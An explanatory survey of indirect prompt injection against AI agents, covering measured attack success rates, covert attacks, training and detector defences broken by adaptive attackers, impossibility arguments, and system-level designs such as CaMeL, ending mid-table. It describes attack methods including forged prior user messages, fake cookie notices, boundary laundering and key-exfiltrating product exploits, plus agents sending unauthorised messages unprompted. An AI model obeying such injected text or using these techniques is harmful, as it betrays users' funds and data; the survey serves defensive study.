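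No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in the browser tests' 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. This is a strong result, but a small risk may remain. If the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks an agent might meet, a true success rate of up to 2.3% would still be consistent with zero successes in 129, at the 95% confidence level. They were not a random sample, so this limit may not hold for new kinds of attack.

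### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can often try again. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At the Arena's lowest rate, 0.5%, the chance of at least one success is about 39% after 100 attempts and passes 50% at 139.

Real attempts are not independent, as the next table shows. It compares measured results with what the formula predicts from the success rate of a single attempt. The rows for Opus 4.6 describe an agent that operates a screen, with thinking on and no safeguards.

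| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Arena attacks | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Opus 4.8, Arena attacks | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Opus 4.5, "very strong" attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, "very strong" attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | almost 100% |

The formula overestimates the success rate in every row, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose attacks never succeed in half the scenarios and succeed 1% of the time in the other half. The average success rate for one attempt is still 0.5%, but 100 attempts succeed in only about 32% of scenarios, and no number of attempts can raise that above 50%. Applying the formula to the average overstates the effect of repeated attempts whenever the odds differ between scenarios.

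A skilled attacker can also do better than the formula predicts, because the formula assumes that *p* stays fixed. Participants in the Arena saw how the agent responded and could revise their text. For several models, successes came faster after thousands of attempts, possibly because participants had found an effective strategy and reused it.

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published tests of agent hijacking, its term for indirect prompt injection, which suggest that the quality of the attack matters a great deal. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and a new one that the institute's red team developed succeeded 81% of the time. Trying attacks 25 times instead of once raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. The model tested is long out of date, but the results are a reason to distrust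 a low success rate measured only with familiar attacks.

An attacker can also repeat an attack across many victims. If someone sends the same planted e-mail to agents at 10,000 firms and each agent has a 0.5% chance of obeying, the expected number of successes is 50. This is true even if the outcomes are not independent, though the actual number could then vary widely. In practice, the success rate would probably be lower than in the Arena, because the sender could not tailor the text to each conversation.

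### Can the user tell?

A user who learns of a fraudulent payment immediately may be able to stop it. *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, August 2026) therefore divides successful attacks into covert ones, which leave no trace in the agent's final reply, and overt ones, which the reply reveals. The researchers tested four models on 949 pairs of user and attacker tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates a bank, a travel service and two office settings. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge whether each reply revealed the attack, and checked its judgements against another model and human labels.

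The table shows the results of an existing attack against undefended models. The last column gives covert attacks as a share of all successful attacks.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks that succeeded covertly | Covert share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.8% | 34.7% | 83% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37.6% | 29.7% | 79% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 22.0% | 11.8% | 54% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.6% | 9.8% | 50% |

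On every model, at least half of the successful attacks were hidden. Lee and colleagues trace this to the order in which the agent works, because its final reply tends to describe whatever it did last. In the 2,087 successful attacks they examined from existing methods, the agent returned to the user's task before replying in 68% of the covert cases and stopped after the attacker's task in 71% of the overt ones. So an attack can stay hidden without the agent trying to deceive anyone. If the invoice agent redirects a payment and then goes back to comparing the printer's figures, its report may cover only the figures.

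Attacks with the same success rate can differ greatly in how visible they are. On LLaMA-3.3-70B, two methods each succeeded about 32% of the time, but one was covert in 2.6% of trials and the other, which Lee and colleagues designed to stay hidden, was covert in 23.8%. Defences can also reduce the number of successful attacks without making the remaining ones easier to notice. When a separate check reviewed each tool call on Qwen3-235B, the success rate of the attack in the table fell from 37.6% to 11.1%, and nine in ten of the remaining successes were covert.

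These models are weaker than current ones, so the hidden share may well have changed. It also varied between models in the Arena, where it was about 24% for Opus 4.5 and 53% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the Arena's judges sometimes applied other criteria as well. Lee and colleagues measured what the reply revealed, not whether a person noticed. A busy manager may miss an overt warning in the reply, and a manager who checks the bank statement may discover a covert theft the next day.

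### Attacks outside the laboratory

These tests begin after planted text has reached the agent, so they do not measure how often criminals plant it or how often an agent in ordinary use reads it. The GitHub and EchoLeak attacks described earlier do not measure this either, because researchers staged them.

Google, in April 2026, and Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, have both reported finding pages on the open web with instructions planted for AI systems. These reports are evidence of attempted attacks, but a scan of web pages can't show whether any agent read the instructions and acted on them. Scans may also pick up jokes and researchers' tests, so the number of planted instructions is a poor guide to the number of victims.

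Confirming that an attack caused harm requires records from the victim's side, such as a log that links a payment to the text that prompted it. Covert attacks are easy to miss because they give the user no reason to check the logs. A small number of confirmed losses would therefore be only weak evidence that losses are rare.

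## Can a model be taught to ignore injected instructions?

Training and filtering can both make an agent less likely to follow planted text, but neither has reliably stopped attackers who know the defence and can keep trying. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that got past all 12 of the published injection and jailbreak defences it tested. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

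### Training the model

An instruction hierarchy ranks the sources of text in the context window by authority. The developer's system prompt comes first, then the user's request, then anything a tool returns. OpenAI researchers proposed training models on such a ranking in 2024. Some training examples contain conflicting instructions, and the model is rewarded for following the higher-ranked source. A model that has learned this well should keep to the manager's request when an e-mail tells it to pay someone else.

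The model has only learned a tendency to follow the ranking, so it still has to work out where each passage came from. A related method, StruQ, adds a special separator for data and trains the model to ignore instructions that come after it. Nasr and colleagues bypassed StruQ in every case they tested, usually with planted text that imitated a system prompt.

SecAlign uses preference training on tasks whose data contains an injection. Each task comes with two answers, one that does the task and one that obeys the injection, and training makes the first more likely and the second less likely. Meta SecAlign, a Llama 3.3 70B retrained this way, completed 73% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 57% for the original Llama. Resistance to injection therefore doesn't have to make a model less useful.

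The main burden of both methods is the training. Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) point out in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* that developers must repeat it whenever they update the underlying model. The methods' main weakness is that the model learns from the attacks its developers thought of. Meta trained SecAlign on template attacks in a setting without tools, and when the model was used as an agent, a search for new attacks succeeded in 96% of scenarios.

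### Marking and screening text

Spotlighting requires no training. The developer puts markers around untrusted text, or changes its format, and tells the model not to obey instructions in it. This adds almost nothing to the running cost, but it can make some models worse at their tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed about as many AgentDojo tasks with spotlighting as without it, while Llama 3.3 70B's completion rate fell from 57% to 39%. The markers are still only text, and Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference in which kinds of attack worked with and without them.

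Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the tool result, in case the model is no longer following it. This fails when the planted text presents the harmful action as a step the user's task requires, because the model can take that step while still following the request.

A detector is a separate model that scans inputs or tool results and blocks anything that looks like an injection. Many detectors are small classifiers trained on harmless text and known attacks. They can protect a model that the developer can't retrain, but each scan adds a step, and they raise false alarms. They also tend to miss attacks that read like ordinary office messages, such as a note saying that company policy requires a certain file to be deleted. A detector strict enough to catch that note would also block many genuine notes.

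MELON detects injected instructions by the agent's behaviour rather than by their wording. It runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a neutral one to summarise the tool results. If the agent proposes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the tool results, and MELON flags it. The second run adds compute, and an attacker can evade detection by writing text that takes effect only in the first run. On Llama 3.3 70B, Nasr and colleagues succeeded in 76% of scenarios without using any knowledge of MELON and in 95% once their attacker knew how it worked.

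Most detectors stop the agent when they detect an injection, but Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, try to let it continue. Their system also reruns the agent's next step, but keeps the user's request and cleans the tool result. If the proposed action depends on what the cleaning removed, the agent continues from the cleaned version. No attack succeeded in their main tests on AgentDojo, which covered three families of attack and three models, and they rightly describe this as no *observed* success. The false alarm rate was between 2% and 5%.

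Yu and colleagues try to avoid having to recognise attacks where they can. Before each tool call, the model states what data it expects, in what format and within what limits, and a second step extracts only that data. If the agent needs a date, a planted paragraph won't be extracted. This works less well when the agent needs the whole text, for instance to summarise an e-mail. The system then treats the text as suspicious if it prompts the model to call a tool. A genuine invoice might fail this test because it could prompt the model to make a payment. Average attack success rates were below 1%, but the researchers measured them with three fixed attack templates.

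### Attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue that such tests are misleading because an attacker normally acts after the defender has chosen a defence and can design the attack around it. In their own attacks, they proposed some text, scored how close it came to working, kept the best candidates and revised them, then repeated the process. They ran this loop in four ways.

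- **Gradient methods** use the model's internal values to work out which words to change. The researchers used this on only one defence and consider it unreliable for language models.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains an attacking model on its own successes. It had 32 sessions of five tries for each target and could read the paper's description of the defence.
- **Search** has a language model rewrite the most promising past attempts, up to 800 times per scenario. Against detectors, the attacker also saw the detector's confidence score.
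- **People** took part in an online competition with more than 500 entrants and $20,000 in prizes.

The next table shows the search results on AgentDojo. The fixed attack is one standard template that comes with the benchmark. The last column is the median number of attempts before the first success, excluding scenarios where the search never succeeded.

| Model and defence | User tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Search succeeds | Median attempts |
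|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no defence | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| with spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| with prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| with PromptGuard (detector) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| with Model Armor (detector) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| with Protect AI (detector) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| with MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| with PIGuard (detector) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
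| Llama 3.3 70B, no defence | 57% | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 73% | 5% | 96% | 37 |

The two success rates aren't directly comparable, because the fixed attack gets one try per scenario, while the search counts as successful if any of up to 800 tries works. Some of the gap therefore comes from having more tries, not from adapting to the defence. But the median successful search needed fewer than 50 tries in every row, which is not many for an automated attacker.

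The other defences also failed. Attacks found by reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, an optimised warning prompt against jailbreaks, and every time against Circuit Breakers, which trains models to resist jailbreaks. They also got past Data Sentinel every time. Data Sentinel is a detector that gives a model a secret word to repeat and treats the text being checked as hostile if the model fails to repeat it. The attacks redefined the task without interfering with the secret word.

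People did better than the search. Of the 29 scenarios both attacked, the entrants as a group succeeded in all 29 and the search in 69%. The best single entrant who tried all 29 managed 75%.

A low attack success rate on a fixed test set mostly shows that a defence handles the attacks in that set. These attacks are usually public, so developers may have trained on them or similar ones, and a real attacker can write different ones. With no added defence, GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed template every time, yet the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of the 37 attack papers they collected generate attacks by automated optimisation, while papers on defences still test mainly against handwritten templates.

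Even if a defence survives a strong adaptive test, that doesn't prove it is safe. The models in the table are also more than a year old, and current ones would probably resist attacks for longer. The lesson about testing should stay relevant longer than the percentages. It also applies to some of the newest results, because developers now test each new model by replaying attacks from Gray Swan's Arena, which are another fixed set.

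### Defences that ignore too much

A defence can also score well by making the agent disregard nearly everything it reads. Such a defence would be useless for the invoice agent, because the manager has asked it to pay only if the printer's figure matches the order. Wang and colleagues call such jobs context-dependent tasks, since the right action depends on what the agent finds. Other examples are following a project's configuration file and carrying out an "if this, then that" instruction.

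Most benchmarks specify the whole task in the user's request, so an agent loses nothing by ignoring instructions in tool results. Wang and colleagues built AgentPI, a benchmark of context-dependent tasks, and tested eight defences on it. They conclude that many defences appear effective on older benchmarks because they suppress context, and that these defences don't carry over to realistic work. None of the eight combined strong and explainable protection with high usefulness and low delay.

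Their review of 41 defence papers supports the same conclusion. They classify 24 of the 25 defences that work on the text or the model as suited only to tasks fixed in advance. Only six of the 41 can pick out a planted passage within a message, which a firm would need in order to remove a line that a thief had added to a genuine invoice and keep the rest. The other 35 work on larger units, and in the coarsest designs the agent abandons the whole job.

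### When a request looks legitimate

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that often nothing about an injected instruction gives it away, so a model can't reliably pick it out. The argument starts from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. The theory holds that a flow of information is proper if it fits the norms of its setting. For example, a patient's test results may properly go to her doctor but not to her employer.

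The theory describes each flow by its sender, its receiver, the person it concerns, the type of information and the conditions under which it may pass. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also describe an agent's actions this way. Suppose the printer's e-mail says that the firm should pay the invoice into a new bank account. The sender appears to be the printer, the receiver of the money is the new account's owner, the firm's funds are at stake, and the action is a payment. The condition is that the manager has allowed the agent to pay the printer if the amount is right. If the printer really has changed banks, the payment is proper. If a thief wrote the e-mail, the new account is not the printer's, and the manager's permission does not cover the payment.

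An agent that blocks every change of payment account will stop the thief, but it will also refuse a genuine request from the printer. If it instead allows changes that come with a plausible explanation, it will pay both the printer and the thief. Requiring the request to mention an earlier conversation doesn't solve this, because the thief can invent one. Whatever conditions a rule sets for allowing the payment, an attacker can try to make them appear to hold.

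The paper's appendix makes this precise with two situations in which the agent sees exactly the same information, but the action is proper in one and an attack in the other. Since the agent can't tell them apart, it acts with the same probability, *p*, in both. It therefore carries out the attack with probability *p* and blocks the proper action with probability 1 − *p*. These two error rates add up to 1, so at least one must be 50% or more. For example, an agent that pays into the new account 20% of the time will pay 20% of the thieves and refuse 80% of the genuine printers.

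Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian call this an "impossibility argument", though its scope is narrower than their title suggests. The proof is sound, but it applies only where two such situations exist, and they say it doesn't show that they exist in every deployment. Better checking can separate the situations. If the manager calls the printer on a number she already has, the genuine request and the forged one no longer look the same. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also predict that such ambiguity will become common as agents gain autonomy. This seems plausible, since a check that needs a person takes away some of that autonomy.

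The proof also leaves out what each error costs. Suppose one in 100 notices of a new account is forged, a theft costs the firm £5,000, and a delayed payment costs £10. Paying every time loses £5,000 per 100 notices, and refusing every time loses £990. Refusing is better, even though it is wrong 99 times out of 100.

The experiments show that current models struggle with such cases. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of business e-mails that differed in one clause. In one e-mail, the sender claimed that the user's assistant already had authority to reply; in the other, the sender said only that an automated reply would be fine. Two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard detector could hardly distinguish the two kinds of e-mail, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The test is hard for a detector that is given only the e-mail, because whether the claim is false depends on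 what the user has said.

When the user had asked only for a summary, the agent should not have replied to either version of the e-mail. Llama 3.3 70B replied to 54% of the e-mails that claimed authority, while SecAlign, which was trained against injections, replied to 88%. SecAlign may have done worse because it had learned to resist the typical wording of an injection, which these e-mails did not contain.

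An adaptive attack was far more effective. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent an unauthorised reply in under 1% of cases when it read the original e-mails. A second copy of Sonnet 4.6 then acted as the attacker and revised the e-mails, with up to 15 rounds in each of three parallel runs. With the revised e-mails, the agent sent an unauthorised reply in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user, which the agent took as a real instruction. The only harm was an unwanted e-mail, and the agent might have been more careful with a payment. But the model could not check on its own whether the user had sent the quoted message, as a mail program could have done.

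### The Defense Trilemma

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, offer a more mathematical limit. It concerns wrappers, programs that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. Each prompt has a score for how unsafe the model's response would be, and prompts that score below some threshold count as safe. The theorem assumes that the space of prompts is connected, meaning all in one piece, that it contains both safe and unsafe prompts, and that the score changes smoothly, without jumps. No wrapper can then have all three of these properties:

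- **Continuity:** similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- **Utility preservation:** safe prompts pass through unchanged.
- **Completeness:** every prompt scores below the threshold after rewriting.

To see why, suppose the prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, each prompt's score is the number itself, and only prompts scoring below the threshold of 0.5 are safe. The wrapper must leave safe prompts such as 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. Continuity then forces it to leave 0.5 unchanged too, even though 0.5 is not safe. A discontinuous wrapper can avoid this by leaving everything under 0.5 unchanged and turning everything else into 0.

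This point on the boundary may be harmless, as Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge. They prove that a region of clearly unsafe prompts also survives the wrapper, but only if the score rises steeply enough there compared with how far the wrapper can lower it. Their results don't cover training, changes to the model's architecture, blocklists and classifiers that make a sharp decision, filters on the model's output, combinations of defences, or human review. This excludes most of the defences in this section. For example, the theorem doesn't apply to a detector that blocks an e-mail outright, because it assumes that the defence makes no such abrupt jump.

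The premises also fit real prompts poorly, because text is made of separate tokens with nothing in between. Bhatt and colleagues therefore prove a version for finite sets. If a wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every prompt safe, it must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. This is hardly a drawback, since a program that deletes a thief's line from an invoice should produce the same text as the invoice without the line. The proofs were checked by computer, which is good evidence that the conclusions follow from the premises but not that the premises describe language models. The theorem gives no reason to think that training must fail.

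### When a lower rate is enough

Neither argument counts against making attacks rarer, and training has done that. The replayed Arena attacks, for example, succeeded less than half as often against Claude Opus 5 as against Opus 4.8. Even the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke often made attacks take more effort. The median search needed 14 attempts against Llama, 37 against SecAlign, and 93 against SecAlign with PIGuard, where the attack failed in 36% of scenarios. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take, so their success rates understate this benefit.

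Clear instructions help too. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave agents 100 e-mail threads that combined an authorised internal task with an unauthorised message to an outsider, with no attacker involved. GPT-5.4 sent the message in 34% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user had said that external messages needed approval, those rates fell to 0% and 12%.

Whether a lower success rate is enough depends on how much effort an attempt takes and how much harm a success does. If a tailored attack takes an hour to prepare and one in 20 works, a success takes about 20 hours on average. At one in 1,000, it takes about 1,000 hours, and few thieves would work that long to steal the money for a small firm's printing bill. A low rate is also good enough when mistakes are easy to undo, as with a draft that someone reads before it goes out.

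It is not enough when attempts cost almost nothing, as with one e-mail sent to thousands of firms, or when a single success would be disastrous. A firm may also not notice attackers practising, because they can do so on another copy of the same model, or even on a different model. The e-mails that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's attacker refined against Claude Sonnet 4.6 also worked, unchanged, on GPT-5.4 in 63% of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 93%. An agent that can empty the firm's account therefore needs a limit that still applies when the model is fooled.

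## What can be enforced outside the model?

A payment cap enforced by a bank's software still works after a thief's e-mail has fooled the model, because the software doesn't process the e-mail. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, which first appeared in May 2026, proposes building agents around limits of this kind. It argues that designers should treat the model as untrusted, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs, and enforce security rules wherever the agent reads files, runs commands or contacts the outside world. Better training still reduces how many attacks reach those points, but the rules should hold for any model.

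### Trusted parts and checked actions

The trusted computing base is the set of components that have to work correctly for a system to be secure. For the invoice agent, it would include the operating system, the software that checks payments and the list of approved suppliers. The model is outside it, and so are most tools and everything they return. Engineers try to keep the base small so that they have less code to get right.

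Inside the base, a reference monitor checks each action against a policy before the action happens. Suppose the policy allows payments of up to £2,000 to suppliers on a list. The monitor checks the amount against the limit and the account number against the list, and the model's reasons for proposing the payment don't affect the result. Protection requires complete mediation, meaning that no action can bypass the monitor. If the agent can also find the banking password in a file and log in to the bank's website, even a perfect check on the payment tool protects very little. The base must also resist tampering, since an agent that can edit the supplier list can pay anyone.

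A monitor that checks only the tool and the recipient can't detect whether an e-mail contains the firm's salaries. Information flow control addresses this by labelling data by source and sensitivity, keeping the labels attached when a program copies or combines the data, and restricting where labelled data may go. Text from the salary file might carry the label "finance only", which would keep it out of e-mails to the printer. Labels can also record how far to trust data, so that the system can block a payment if the account number came from a stranger's e-mail.

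It is hard to track the labels accurately through a language model. When a model reads the salary file and the printer's e-mail together, there is no reliable way to tell which parts of its answer came from which source, so the safe assumption is that the whole answer carries both labels. After a few steps nearly everything carries every label, and a strict policy then blocks nearly everything. Practical systems therefore need exceptions, such as letting the manager release one figure from a confidential file, and security researchers have long struggled to authorise these safely.

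Someone also has to write the policy. A monitor can enforce a limit of £2,000, but it can't enforce "do not share sensitive data" until somebody defines which data are sensitive. A language model could write the policy or act as the monitor, but security would then depend on a model again. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out that if such a monitor is right 99% of the time, attackers can look for the 1% of cases it gets wrong.

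### Eleven attacks

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies these ideas to eleven attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products. It marks which of five principles each one broke: least privilege, tamper resistance of the trusted computing base, complete mediation, secure information flow and allowance for human error. All eleven broke secure information flow, so the last column below lists only the other principles each attack broke.

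| Product attacked | What planted text led the agent to do | Other principles broken |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (2024) | Hide private data in a link for the user to click | Least privilege, complete mediation |
| Devin, exposed ports | Make its files available on the internet through a testing tool | Least privilege |
| Devin, leaked secrets | Send secret keys out through its command line or browser | Least privilege |
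| Cursor | Leak keys after reading a support ticket | Least privilege |
| Claude Code | Send keys out through server look-ups | Least privilege |
| Claude operating a computer ("AI ClickFix") | Paste a command from a web page into a terminal | Least privilege, human error |
| ChatGPT memory | Store an instruction that leaked later chats | Tamper resistance |
| Amp | Change its own settings so that harmful commands could run | Tamper resistance |
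| DeepSeek | Run a script that stole the user's login | Complete mediation |
| Command-line assistants ("Terminal DiLLMa") | Print hidden codes that the terminal obeyed | Complete mediation |
| ChatGPT Operator | Copy personal details from a logged-in site to the attacker's page | Human error |

The eleven-out-of-eleven result for information flow is less striking than it looks, because the paper uses the principle broadly. It covers secret data leaving the machine in the Claude Code case, but in the exposed-ports case the paper also objects that Devin accepted instructions from an unknown source. Preventing the leak requires secrecy labels, refusing the instructions requires trust labels, and a product could have only one kind. The choice of attacks also makes the result less striking, since ten of the eleven come from Embrace The Red, whose author helped write the paper, and most of them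 steal data.

The marks in the table are also approximate. For example, the description of the ChatGPT memory attack lists a breach of least privilege that the table omits. Nobody reran the attacks with the principles in force, and the paper acknowledges that several of the defences it recommends depend on unsolved research problems. Its analysis shows that familiar security failures contributed to the attacks, but it is less clear how many of the attacks a working product could have prevented.

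### Design patterns and the Rule of Two

A designer can avoid some of these difficulties by building an agent that does less. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) think general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees. They propose six narrower designs based on the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences.

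| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through those results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted text | Change what a planned call contains, such as the body of an e-mail |
| Map-reduce | A separate model with no harmful tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
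| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another reads untrusted text and has no tools | Falsify the second model's answers |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a whole program that calls tools and tool-less models | Change the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's prompt once the model has turned it into a query | Influence the query, but not the reply |

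Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate map-reduce with an agent that finds the month's invoices and e-mails them to the accounts department. A malicious file could cause an ordinary agent to send other files to the attacker. Under map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. The attacker can still get the malicious file included among the invoices, but could also have got a file included by submitting a real invoice.

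Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, gives a quicker test. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties:

- it processes untrusted input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent should be supervised, through a person's approval or some other reliable check. The invoice agent has all three, since it reads the printer's e-mail, sees the firm's accounts and makes payments.

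The firm could split the job, with one session reading the e-mail and another making the payment. This helps only if the first session passes on something narrow, such as an amount and an invoice number, because a written summary may include the thief's instruction. An agent that satisfies the rule can still do harm, since sending fraudulent e-mails in the firm's name requires no private data. The rule is therefore better for identifying designs that need more protection than for certifying that the rest are safe.

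### CaMeL, step by step

Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern in 2023. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues developed it into a system called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). In CaMeL, a planning model writes a program, a quarantined model reads untrusted text, and an interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.

Suppose the manager asks the agent to send the March accounts to the accountant, whose address is in the minutes of a meeting. The planner sees this request and the descriptions of the available tools, but not the minutes. It writes a program, which in simplified form might be:

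```
minutes  = read_file("meeting minutes")
address  = ask_reader("What is the accountant's e-mail address?", minutes)
accounts = read_file("March accounts")
send_email(to=address, attachment=accounts)
```

The interpreter then carries it out.

1. It opens the minutes and stores the text under the name `minutes`. The planner never sees the contents.
2. It gives the text to the quarantined model, which finds an address. This model has no tools, so it can only return an answer.
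3. It labels each value. The address came from a document that outsiders can edit, and the accounts came from a file that only certain people may read.
4. Before sending the e-mail, it checks the labels against a policy. The policy might say that a confidential file may go only to people who already have access to it.

Suppose an outsider adds an instruction to the minutes to send the staff's salaries as well. The attack fails because the program has no step that opens the salary file, and the planner, which can't read the instruction, won't add one. A better attack would make the quarantined model return the outsider's address instead of the accountant's. The program would then run as written and send the accounts to the outsider, unless the policy stopped it. Under the policy above, the interpreter would block this because the outsider has no access to the accounts. It would also block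 sending them to a new accountant whom nobody had yet added to the list.

CaMeL therefore offers two guarantees of different strength. The first is control-flow integrity, which means the agent can take only steps that the planner wrote from trusted information. Untrusted text may influence which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a branch. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal study of such designs, concludes that an injection can't add a tool call and can only make an answer wrong. The second is that every call obeys the policy, and how well this protects the firm depends on the policy.

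The labels have to cover what a program's choice of branch reveals, as well as the data it copies. Suppose a program reads confidential notes and then sends the printer one of two fixed messages, depending on whether the budget exceeds £1,000. Neither message contains anything from the notes, but the printer can tell from the message whether the budget is over £1,000. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* gives a similar example, in which a secret leaks because the labels follow data but ignore the choice of branch.

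### When one protected agent instructs another

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent, and it can fail when several protected agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) describes a system in which a coordinator gets job applicants' details from a database agent and asks a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. Each agent used CaMeL, without extra policies. The researchers planted an instruction in the database, and neither the coordinator's planner nor the database agent's planner saw it. But the instruction reached the notification agent's planner, because the coordinator included the summary in its request. That planner treated the whole request as trusted and added a step that e-mailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

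Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, since untrusted text becomes trusted by crossing from one agent to another. They propose sending instructions and data through separate channels and keeping the labels attached. They tested this on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with five models and 949 attack cases per model. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and never with the separate channels. All the attacks that succeeded against CaMeL on each agent used the boundary between agents. Because the attacks were fixed in advance, the zero success rate is weaker evidence of security than the design itself, which keeps untrusted text from reaching a subordinate's planner.

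### The cost in completed tasks

A planner that can't see what the tools return has to anticipate it, for example by writing instructions for handling a table before knowing what the table contains. To make this workable, Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of every tool's output format. On 112 professional tasks, putting CaMeL on each agent reduced completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and the separate channels reduced the average by another 3.2 points. CaMeL reduced completion by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so better planners evidently lose less, though a firm would still notice a loss of that size.

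Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder still, because where to click depends on what appears. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planner write one program for the whole job, including what to do if a cookie notice appeared or a click failed. At each stage, the program uses a quarantined model to read the screen and checks whether an expected condition holds before acting. These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches for ordinary AgentDojo tasks.

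Foerster and colleagues report that a protected agent kept up to 57% of an undefended agent's performance. That figure comes from 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without the defence, and it counts a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. On its first attempt, the protected agent completed 28% of them. Five attempts are useful only if something can identify the successful one, and trying again can't undo a wrong e-mail that the agent has already sent.

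An attacker also has more ways to mislead the quarantined model. In an attack they call branch steering, Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, and the agent clicked it because its program included a step for dismissing cookie notices. Comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code stopped some versions of the attack. Asking a second model stopped few without also blocking genuine notices. A policy is hard to apply here because the effect of a click depends on what is at that point on the screen.

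*Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) recovers most of the lost performance by planning one action at a time. The system covers the untrusted parts of the screen with labelled blanks. The planner then writes a small program for the next action, which fixes what it will ask about the hidden text and how it may use the answer. For instance, a customer's review may supply the words to type into a shop's "Description" field, but it can't change which field the agent uses. The system also finds the field on the covered screen, so a misleading advertisement can't redirect the click.

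This system completed 53.6% of 400 web tasks, averaged over three recent models, compared with 55.1% for an undefended agent and 13.2% for the version that plans the whole job. Choudhary and colleagues ran no attacks in these tests, so the case for its security rests on the design. The design also assumes that something has already sorted the screen correctly into trusted and untrusted parts. A shop's developer can do that for the shop's own pages, but it is much harder for an agent that visits any site.

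### The right tool with the wrong values

Many checks on an agent's actions test whether the task needs the tool being used. An attacker can pass them by changing the amount or the recipient but not the tool. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) calls this task tampering. In one of its cases, a user asks the agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and says that the platform's order record determines the refund. The record allows $899.99, but the buyer's evidence lists $1,074.99. The agent is supposed to issue a refund, so a monitor that checks only the tool would let either payment through.

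The benchmark has 90 cases, set in an office, a software project and an online marketplace. For each case, Zhang and colleagues wrote attacks that seek the same harmful result by targeting different beliefs. In a refund case, for example, the attack on the agent's objective is an instruction to refund the larger sum. The attack on its observations is a claim that the recorded figure leaves out a repair allowance, and the attack on its beliefs about the current state is a claim that the platform has already authorised the larger sum. The other attacks concern the decision rules, the available actions and their consequences.

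The table shows attack success rates averaged across five models. Each attempt is one run of the agent on one planted text. The last column shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Defence | All attacks | On the objective | On observations | On state | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
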